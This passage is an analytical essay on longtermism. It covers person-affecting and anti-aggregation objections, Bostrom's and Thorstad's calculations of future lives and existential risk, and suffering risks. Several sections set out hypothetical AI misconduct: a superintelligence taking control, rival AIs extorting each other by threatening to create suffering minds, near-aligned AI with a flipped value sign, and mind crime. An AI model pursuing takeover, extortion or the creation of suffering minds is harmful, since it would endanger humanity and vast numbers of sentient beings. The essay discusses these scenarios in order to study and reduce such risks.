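Many person-affecting theorists accept the condition about misery, because without it they couldn't object to creating a child who would only suffer. For them, preventing an AI-backed tyranny that tormented people for a million years would be as urgent as for anyone who holds the total view.

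It is harder to explain whom a milder tyranny harms. Suppose its subjects have dull, unfree lives that are still worth living. In a free society, different couples would meet and have children at different times, so after a few generations the population would consist of different people. Nobody living under the tyranny by then could complain that freedom would have been better for them, because without the tyranny they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

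Greaves and MacAskill offer a fallback position to anyone who doubts that extra happy lives are good. According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, they argue that strong longtermism can rest on improving how well future people live, given that a large population will exist. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* argues that the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that we have a duty to do this. We might grant that a free future is better and still deny that we owe it to anyone to bring it about.

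The longtermist can answer that this argument proves too much. If non-identity removes our reasons to prevent the dull tyranny, it also removes many of our reasons to store nuclear waste safely, because over several centuries that policy will also change who is born, yet most people think we should store it safely. So the case for preventing extinction for the sake of future people depends heavily on line 4, but the case for preventing lasting misery doesn't, and the case for preventing lasting oppression requires only a premise that many people already use.

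### Complaints that do not add up

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran (2025) assumes that future people have the same claims on our help as anyone alive, and grants that long-term projects do the most expected good. She objects to longtermism because she denies that we may always add up many people's small claims to outweigh one person's large claim.

In Curran's first case, a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills a man on the track, but this will make every passenger late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop it, however many passengers there are. No one experiences the sum of their delays, and it seems disrespectful to the man to weigh those delays against his life.

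In her second case, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research, which would reduce the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation:

- 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50.

But each patient faces near-certain death, while each citizen's chance of survival rises by only 1 in 2 million. If we compare people's claims one by one, the patients have the stronger claims.

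Some critics of aggregation allow smaller claims to add up if they are serious enough to be relevant to the larger one, so many cases of paralysis might together outweigh one death. Curran counts a smaller harm as relevant if a person may refuse to bear it when bearing it would save someone else from the larger harm. If a child is choking across a road, Harry must cross to help, even at a tiny risk that a car will hit him. So tiny risks of death are not relevant to near-certain death, and Arthur must still treat the patients.

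Longtermists might reply that Arthur should look at what will happen to people rather than at each person's odds. If the citizens' risks were independent, he could expect the research to save about 50 of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill everybody or nobody, so Arthur can be almost certain that his donation will save no one. He therefore can't justify it to the patients by pointing to 50 people he expects to save. Curran's chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* extends the worry to contractualism, the moral theory that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. She argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

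Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, agrees that longtermism conflicts with anti-aggregative views and thinks longtermists should argue against those views rather than try to accommodate them. Chappell made one such argument in the comments on his post, after a commenter attributed to Mogensen the view that benefits add up when we judge outcomes but perhaps not when we judge what to do. Chappell replied that it is strange to think you ought to do something while hoping you will fail. On that view, if the delays make stopping the train the worse outcome, the bystander should pull the lever to stop it but hope that the lever jams.

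Another problem with Curran's argument is that it also counts against AI safety work done for the sake of living people, since the people in Arthur's country are at risk within their own lifetimes. The argument is strongest against a single donor whose effect is tiny. A national programme that reduced everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points might pass the relevance test, since it is less clear that Harry must accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. But the programme would probably still save nobody, as would a flood barrier that will probably never face a flood. Anyone who stops here has to explain why we may build the barrier while there are patients to treat, or accept that we may not build it.

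### Favouring people alive today

Nanda gives distant people less weight, but whether this blocks the argument depends on the form of the discount. If every future person counts for a hundredth as much as someone alive today, 100 trillion future people still count for as much as a trillion people today would, which is far more than everyone alive.

A discount that compounds has a much larger effect. At 1% a year, with 100 million new lives beginning each year, the whole future counts for only about as much as 10 billion present lives, however long it lasts. But at that rate, someone who dies a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th as much as someone who dies today. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley deny that the moral importance of an event depends on its date. That seems right to most philosophers who have considered it. The 3% and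 7% rates in Shulman and Thornley's calculation are compatible with this view, because governments can discount money because it earns interest and later generations may be richer.

Our relationships with living people are a more plausible reason to favour them. Parents may put their own children first, and Unruh suggests that our reasons to help may depend on our commitments and relationships, in addition to or instead of the number of people affected. Chappell accepts that relationships can give us further reasons, but denies that they cancel our reasons to help everyone else. His reply works better against the view that relationships matter instead of numbers than against the view that both matter, because a person can give future strangers real weight and still think that a dying neighbour has a stronger claim, even if we can't calculate how much stronger.

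### Accepting only the weaker claim

Many people accept only weak longtermism, which is roughly what Greaves and colleagues mean by "longtermism". *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends stopping there. Its author believes that future people matter, is broadly consequentialist and wants to reduce existential risk, but rejects the low standard that strong longtermism sets for speculative projects. If the expected number of future lives is a trillion trillion, the bednet standard would justify spending the entire yearly output of the United States to cut existential risk by five ten-trillionths of a percentage point.

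The post compares this to picking stocks. An investor may have a clever argument that one country's shares will do best, but will probably earn more by diversifying, because such arguments so often fail. Similarly, a donor might calculate that a model treaty on space settlement does more good than malaria prevention, even though the scholars drafting it have no track record and little influence. The post recommends well-supported work on existential risk, continued spending on present needs, and a coalition that doesn't depend on guesses about the size of the future.

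A longtermist can accept most of this, since it overlaps a great deal with minimal longtermism, and only severe distrust of the calculation would change the answer. If there is only a 1% chance that the estimate of 100 trillion lives is right, and otherwise the project achieves nothing, a billion dollars has to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 4 million instead of 1 in 400 million. The more serious problem is that a speculative project might do harm. The post gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could use to steer one towards an enemy. If we can't tell whether a project's effect is good or bad, multiplying the estimate by 1% doesn't help.

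The author also suggests that pursuing nearer goals is often the best way to help the far future. Greaves and MacAskill allow that bednets might also be best for the far future, but think this unlikely. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the projects people chose for their benefits this decade were also the best for the next million years.

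## Where do the astronomical numbers come from?

The comparison with bednets used only 100 trillion future lives, all of them on Earth. Estimates of 10³⁰ lives or more (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) add people living around other stars, minds running on computers, or both. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction does more expected good than the same money spent on bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could check whether a project had achieved such a small reduction, so the case for funding it depends heavily on whether the estimate of 10³⁰ lives is believable.

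### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later instead of sooner. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposed that an advanced civilisation would use its stars to power computers running human minds:

- Stars in the supercluster: 10¹³.
- Computing power available from each star: 10⁴² operations per second.
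- Computing power needed for one human mind: 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- Minds per star: 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵.
- Minds in the supercluster: 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second, since a century has about 3 billion seconds. For readers who doubt that computers could run human minds, Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and more than 10 trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay.

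The shakiest input is the computing power of a star, which Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript about planet-sized computers. Even if that figure is a million times too high, a century's delay still means 10³² fewer lives. He was right that the exact numbers don't matter for his purpose, but it matters much more whether anyone will ever settle the supercluster.

Bostrom argued that these numbers are a strong reason to speed up technological progress, but an even stronger reason to prioritise safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might change the date of settlement by years or decades. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce good lives at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. He concluded that reducing existential risk should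 be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

The answer is less one-sided for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who also has to count the people now alive who would die because of a delay. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will live to enjoy a settled universe.

(Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay. Other writers now usually mean the cost of never settling space at all, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.)

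### Later estimates

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, put the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰, more than a billion billion times the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. Most of these lives would be digital and far from Earth. Newberry found that someone extremely pessimistic about such scenarios should still expect about 10²⁸.

The estimate falls so little because the largest scenarios dominate an expected value. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios range from 10¹⁴ lives on Earth to 10³⁶ in the Milky Way. A one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁶ lives contributes 10³⁰ by itself, and making that chance a hundred times smaller still leaves 10²⁸.

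Getting from 10¹⁴ to numbers like these requires our descendants to settle space or create digital minds. The extra lives must also keep adding value, however many have come before. Bostrom's conclusion requires only that one significant component of value grow with the population, even if another, such as diversity, levels off.

Beckstead defended adding up value in an interview with Muehlhauser, using two cases. In one, civilisation on Earth is a billion years old and about to end, and its people can settle one more planet for another billion years. In the other, they have already filled a large part of the galaxy for 100 trillion years and can settle the same planet at the end. Settling it seems more important in the first case. Beckstead shared this intuition but attributed it to a bias. He cited an experiment in which people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving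 the same number in a camp of 250,000. The bias explains the intuition fairly well, but that doesn't show that someone who keeps the intuition on reflection is making a mistake.

The remaining premise is that humanity will survive long enough to have all these descendants. Even the figure of 100 trillion requires a million years without extinction.

### If the danger never ends

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, and examines what happens if the danger continues. He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, who is a longtermist himself. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the probability that a catastrophe ends humanity in any given century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future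 is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we remove all of this century's risk but leave later centuries as dangerous as before. We are then certain to get this century's v, and the total becomes:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v. Eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, whether that risk was 20% or 0.1%. A higher risk means there is more to eliminate but also a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

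A constant extinction risk of 20% per century removes most of what future generations added to the case for reducing that risk rather than buying bednets. If each century contains 10 billion lives, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives. To match bednets, a billion dollars must then lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 200,000. The required reduction was 1 in 400 million with 100 trillion lives at stake, and 1 in 33,000 when counting only people alive today.

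In a later paper, Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated Greaves and MacAskill's estimates with a constant risk:

| Scenario | Lives if no catastrophe happens | Expected lives at 0.1% risk per century | Expected lives at 20% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar system for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
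| Milky Way for 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The Milky Way figure remains enormous at a 20% risk per century, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is fully populated from the start. At a tenth of the speed of light, it takes 1,000 centuries to reach stars 10,000 light-years away. The chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10⁹⁷ if the risk is 20% per century, and 37% if it is 0.1%. Settling the galaxy therefore adds little to the argument unless the risk falls first.

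The problem also remains if centuries gradually become more valuable. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%.

Suppose instead that value jumped suddenly because digital minds made every century after this one a million times as valuable. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 800,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20% forever. Thorstad's result is therefore much weaker against someone who expects a huge digital population soon.

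### The time of perils

The more common way to restore the large figures is to suppose that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if we survive it. Thorstad models this as N centuries with risk r, followed by a much lower risk s in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is always less than v. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach safety. If r is 20%, the dangerous period lasts two centuries, s is 0.1%, and we cut this century's risk by a tenth, the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. With constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v.

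| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to end soon and the world has to be extremely safe afterwards. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two centuries, the same cut in risk would be worth 16,000v, not counting any larger population in space.

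One reason to expect such a fall is that humanity may become wiser, as Ord hopes, with virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity has limited effects. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government, the new government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as that country does alone. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, it would be less than seven times as many.

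Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they should spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In his model, this spending can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people worried about extinction blame new technologies. His result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

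Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A few colonists on Mars probably wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence that already controlled Earth.

### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, because that possibility raises too many questions to settle there. This is a large omission for people who started with worry about AI. They may think that humanity faces the danger of superintelligent AI only once, and that if the first such system is safe, it could help prevent pandemics and wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous successor.

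In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) explain how institutions run by AI might last. Unlike people, digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare themselves with earlier versions to check that their goals haven't changed. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, someone could use it to enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi also think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the groups that settle them first could keep them.

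These arguments about what future technology could do have not been tested. They also don't support the conclusion that the time of perils requires. Institutions that last forever would keep humanity safe only if they were good at preventing catastrophes, and permanent rivalry between armed groups might keep the risk high.

A longtermist can reply that even a small chance of a much safer future makes the gain large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after two centuries at 20%. If it does fall, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 160,000v, so the 1% chance alone contributes 1,600v. To bring the gain back to roughly v, we would have to put the chance of such a safe future below about 1 in 160,000. That seems much too confident, given how little anyone knows about the next thousand years. This is the best reply to Thorstad's argument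 from constant risk, though it makes the value of our efforts depend almost entirely on one favourable scenario.

### Thorstad's other criticisms

Thorstad's later paper begins with a claim Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

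Thorstad objects that this seemingly tiny change may require an enormous one. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk must stay below about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher, and we have little control over the risks people will face a million years from now. Bostrom's arithmetic works if later centuries will be safe anyway, because a small cut in this century's risk then raises the chance of getting the whole future by the same amount. Answering Thorstad's objection therefore requires evidence that the danger will end.

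The paper's next criticism is that people often evaluate work on one risk as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. On their most favourable figures, this would cost about 13 cents per year of life saved. Assuming a total existential risk of 20% per century raises the cost to $50. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, above the roughly $100 that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for the best global health programmes. With a total risk of 1% per century, the same model gives a cost of at most $50, again below the benchmark.

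His remaining criticism concerns population size. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people a place could support, which is weak evidence of how many will live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and well below 2 in many countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction.

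Thorstad considers two ways the decline might reverse. Groups with large families could come to make up most of the population, but birth rates are falling in those groups too, and children often don't share their parents' preferences. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but much weaker evidence about the next ten thousand years. Even a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives adds 100 trillion to the expected number.

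Slow population growth would also delay settlement. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity expands in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Work on preventing extinction then beats work on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumed instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, that threshold fell to about 0.15%.

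Digital minds could avoid both problems, because someone could program them to multiply and spread. Thorstad notes that a person who wants the largest possible population might then prioritize digital minds at the expense of human beings. He leaves readers to judge this, but it should at least trouble anyone who began by wanting to protect people from AI.

### Other ways to affect a vast future

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the stakes could be vast, since there may be about 10²² star systems within reach. But they reject Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, because we may be able to make the future much better or worse without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

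They imagine that terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable forever. If V is the value of the future without that government:

- No world government: 0.99 × V = 0.99V.
- World government: 1.00 × 0.95V = 0.95V.

Bostrom's rule favours the world government, even though its expected value is lower.

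The rule would still be reliable in practice if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One reason to believe this is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually discover what is right and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care.

Another possibility is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so that most futures without a catastrophe come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible for happy societies but not for miserable ones, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. (Suffering in large futures raises further problems of its own.)

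Or perhaps the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that only the best ones matter. Even then, groups with different values might divide space among themselves. If the groups that put resources to the best uses controlled 30% of the total, the future could have about 30% of its possible value, and increasing their share would make it better.

MacAskill and Assadi think society is at least as likely this century to lock in some set of values or institutions as to go extinct. They recommend work on the rights of digital minds, on how countries share resources in space, and on keeping any one company or country from controlling AGI.

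A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, *Against Maxipok*, replied that most harmful lock-ins with predictable lasting effects would leave the future with less than 10% of its possible value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If so, Bostrom's rule would be right more often than MacAskill and Assadi suggest. It would still be wrong about the world government in their example and about a future divided between good and bad rulers.

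### Longtermists who don't rely on the numbers

Some longtermists avoid using the numbers in politics because voters would never accept the sacrifices they seem to justify. Others distrust calculations in which one very large estimate can outweigh every other consideration.

MacAskill and Assadi raise this problem when they discuss how much better the best uses of resources might be than ordinary ones. Suppose we are unsure whether the best uses are ten times or a thousand times as good. If we average the two, the larger number accounts for most of the result. We could also consider a hundred thousand times, or ten billion times, and it would be hard to justify lowering the probability of each larger number fast enough to stop the average from growing without limit. They take this as a sign that averaging gives too much weight to extreme possibilities.

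Thorstad gives another reason for caution that a longtermist could share. If researchers overlooked the risk in later centuries, the other dangers and the falling birth rate, they have probably overlooked other important things too. Accounting for some of those could raise the estimates, so the current numbers could be too low as well as too high.

Beckstead told Muehlhauser that moral uncertainty might limit what follows from longtermism. He mentioned a proposal by Bostrom and Ord to treat moral theories like parties in a parliament. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, so a theory doesn't gain seats by implying more is at stake. On this approach, someone who is 60% confident in longtermism might still devote a good deal of effort to other concerns. Beckstead was very unsure how it would work in practice.

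## Why might suffering risks outrank extinction risks?

If the future could hold 10³⁰ lives, it matters a great deal whether those lives are worth living. The usual case for preventing extinction assumes that most of them would be. Some longtermists doubt this enough to prioritize suffering risks (s-risks), risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, over extinction risks.

Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that settling space would probably increase the total amount of suffering. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defined suffering risks (s-risks) as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Here "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The paper was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on s-risks. Sotala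 and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead required that the suffering vastly exceed all that has ever existed on Earth.

An s-risk does not have to threaten humanity's survival. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, where some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Few people would call this an existential catastrophe, since there would be only one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones. But there would be about 100 trillion times as many unhappy individuals as people who have ever lived.

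Sotala and Gloor separate three kinds of outcome:

- Astronomical suffering: a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- Net suffering: at some point in time, more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: the same is true of all the people who will ever live.

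A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept either of the first two if it came with a much larger number of happy lives. The third is worse than extinction even on this view, at least if the happy lives are about as good as the miserable ones are bad.

### How it could happen

Much of the worry is about minds that run on computers, because there could be so many of them and they might have no protection. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligent AI that builds vast numbers of worker programs. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, and it might be the simplest way to guide a program too. In that case, an AI that didn't care about suffering would build workers that feel pain. The AI might have less use for joy. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt a specific response, such as running away, while positive emotions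 lead us to play, build skills and make friends, which a worker program may not need to do.

An AI might also simulate conscious people to study them and then destroy them, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Humans could do something similar for fun. Players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of characters, and characters in future games might have feelings. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls s-risks like these "incidental", because the suffering is a by-product of some other goal, and calls s-risks "agential" when someone causes the suffering on purpose.

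Cruelty is the most obvious kind of agential s-risk. A ruler who could keep prisoners alive forever could also punish them forever. Sotala and Gloor warn about a plan in which the first superintelligent AI gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million is a determined sadist, about 8,300 people would use theirs to torture others.

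Conflict between powerful AI systems could lead to deliberate suffering even if none of them is sadistic. An AI that cares about suffering is more vulnerable to one kind of extortion than an AI that doesn't. A rival indifferent to suffering can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless it gets its way. If the other AI refuses, the rival may have to carry out the threat to keep future threats believable.

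An almost successful attempt to give AI human values could be worse than a complete failure. An AI with alien goals may have little reason to create minds like ours, whereas one that has learnt nearly everything we value might fill space with them but get one important detail wrong. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such values would preserve the pain. If an AI contains a full description of what humans value, a small error, such as a flipped sign, could also make it pursue the exact opposite.

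These scenarios all involve technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether a program can suffer, or how complex it would have to be. If very simple programs can, an indifferent AI might create suffering on a huge scale as a side effect. Many of these scenarios become much less likely if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

### When the priority changes

Someone who accepts astronomical stakes needs three more premises to put s-risks first. Futures with astronomical suffering must be likely enough to matter, and we must be able to make them less likely. They must also carry enough weight, either because suffering counts for more than happiness or because the worst futures are much worse than good ones are good.

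Suppose extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a good future worth +1 and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −w. The expected value of survival is:

(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × w) = 0.99 − 0.01w.

This is zero when w is 99. If w is larger, survival is bad in expectation, so the earlier advice to reduce extinction risk is backwards.

The priority changes long before that. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a donor can pay for one of two projects. One cuts the extinction risk by a tenth, to 9%. The other cuts the 1% chance of a terrible future by a tenth, to 0.9%, and raises the chance of a good future by the same 0.1 percentage points. The first project gains 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.01w). The second gains 0.9 × 0.001 × (1 + w), where the 0.9 is the chance that humanity survives, since the project only matters if it does.

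| Badness of the terrible future (w) | Expected value of survival | Gain from cutting extinction risk | Gain from cutting s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0.0018 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.0049 | 0.0459 |
| 200 | −1.01 | −0.0101 | 0.1809 |

At w = 50, the donor should be glad if humanity survives but should still choose the s-risk project, which does about nine times as much good. So someone can think s-risks outrank extinction risks without thinking extinction would be good.

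### Reasons to think the worst futures weigh more

Negative utilitarianism is the view that only reducing suffering counts. On this view, the good future is worth 0 instead of +1, so any chance of the terrible one makes survival bad in expectation. Most people find this view hard to accept, but w could be large for several other reasons.

One way is to combine two modest assumptions. Suppose the good future has 10³⁰ happy lives, and the terrible one has ten times as many lives, each so bad that it would take ten happy lives to make up for it. Then w is 100. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. Ten to one doesn't seem extreme if the suffering is a lifetime of torture. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, could easily accept a higher rate.

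Another reason is that the value of happy societies may level off while the badness of miserable ones does not, which MacAskill and Assadi found plausible. If so, the terrible future could be far more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good, even if a single happy life and a single miserable one matter equally.

Some people go further and deny that any amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. They can point to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If enough happiness always outweighs suffering, a world of blissful people is worse than a world where a great many people are in agony, provided the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Making suffering count a hundred times as much doesn't avoid this, because we can add a hundred times as many of the barely good lives. But their own view implies something about as hard to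 accept, which is that one person's torture would make a galaxy of happy people worse than an empty one.

Caution about bad outcomes can even reverse the advice to prevent extinction, without changing the value of either future. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, pointed out that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. He used this point in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which argues that consequentialists should give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* explains that the philosopher Lara Buchak treats this kind of caution as a reasonable judgement that improving the worst possible outcome matters more than improving the best one.

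In one simple version, we start with the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability:

−w + 0.99² × (1 + w) = 0.9801 − 0.0199w.

Survival now becomes worse than extinction when w is about 49, half the earlier figure. This might reasonably lead a person to distrust the decision rule, especially since different people would square the probability, cube it or leave it unchanged.

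### Is the expected future good?

Nobody knows whether the chance of a terrible future is anywhere near 1%. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first considered what would happen if civilisation as we know it spread into space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have lives that are worse than nothing, and small wild animals often die painfully soon after birth. In their rough model, the total was positive when each animal counted in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives insects much more weight. The answer therefore depends on a technical choice that few people have an opinion about, so extrapolating from today doesn't tell us much.

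Their better argument is that it would be strange if our descendants valued exactly what we find terrible. They may want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we are indifferent to. Far more people want to help strangers than to torture them. If a civilisation spends even a small part of its resources on creating minds designed to be very happy, and much less on minds designed to suffer, it could contain more happiness than suffering, even if most of its members care about neither. Carl Shulman made a similar point in 2012, assuming that a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain.

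This is a good reason to doubt that suffering will be the main product of a large future, but it is less reassuring about suffering as a by-product. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012 and kept many of them in dreadful conditions. Ben West, whose view Sotala and Gloor discuss, replies that people are lazy rather than evil, so they will give up factory farming once lab-grown meat is cheaper. That may well happen, but people who stop causing suffering only for convenience might start again if their incentives change.

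Shulman's assumption also fails for anyone who thinks a good life needs more than pleasure. Many people would find a universe of mindless bliss only slightly good, because it would contain no friendship, knowledge or freedom. For them, a good future requires many things to go right at once, whereas agony alone is enough to make a future terrible.

Althaus and Gloor accept that the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering in expectation, but they object to claims that there will be a million times as much, an estimate some prominent effective altruists had given them privately. The remaining disagreement between the two sides is largely about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. If there will be 100 times as much happiness as suffering, someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering would consider survival good, while someone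 who thinks it takes a thousand would consider it bad.

### What might replace us

The calculation also assumed that the universe would be empty without us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this is a mistake, because another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same region of space. Suppose our own future would be worth −1. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else would take our place and create a future worth −3, extinction is worth 0.5 × −3 = −1.5, so our survival is better. If the chance is 20%, extinction is worth −0.6, which is better than our survival.

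These figures are guesses. A new technological species on Earth might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and by then it could reach less of the universe than we could. We also have no evidence that aliens would be crueller than humans.

The point matters more for AI because an AI that killed everyone would already be here and might settle space itself. Extinction caused by AI might therefore be followed by a great deal of suffering. Keeping AI under control could reduce both extinction risk and suffering risk, an advantage that preventing an asteroid impact doesn't have.

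Another argument for survival is that wiser descendants could decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this adds little. If people were good enough to hold back for moral reasons, their settling space would probably have gone fairly well anyway, while a tyrant or an indifferent AI would not hold back. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to hold back added only 0.07.

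### How likely, and can anyone help?

The Center for Reducing Suffering considers the probability of astronomical suffering "not negligible". Althaus and Gloor argue that it may be fairly high, because many routes could lead there and only one has to. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of leading there, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

However, each route depends on several conditions. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that programs can suffer, a 30% chance that our descendants fill space with computers, and a 10% chance that whoever is in charge then allows terrible suffering. Multiplying these gives 0.9%. The routes also share many conditions, so if programs can't suffer, most of the routes fail together. And we could just as easily write a long list of routes to a wonderful future.

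If the chance of a terrible future is only 1 in 10,000, w would have to exceed 9,999 for survival to be bad in expectation. If the s-risk project still cut that risk by a tenth, w would have to exceed 999 for the donor to choose it. These thresholds are much harder to defend than 99 and 9.

It is also unclear what a donor could do. Many other people and institutions will influence the far future, and they may cancel out the effects of anything we do now. Althaus and Gloor reply that avoiding the worst outcomes is probably easier than reaching the best ones, which requires getting almost everything right. Sotala and Gloor suggest designing AI to fall back on a simple, harmless goal if its main goal fails certain safety tests. They also mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid giving AI a complete description of human values, so that a sign error couldn't make it pursue anything worse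 than death.

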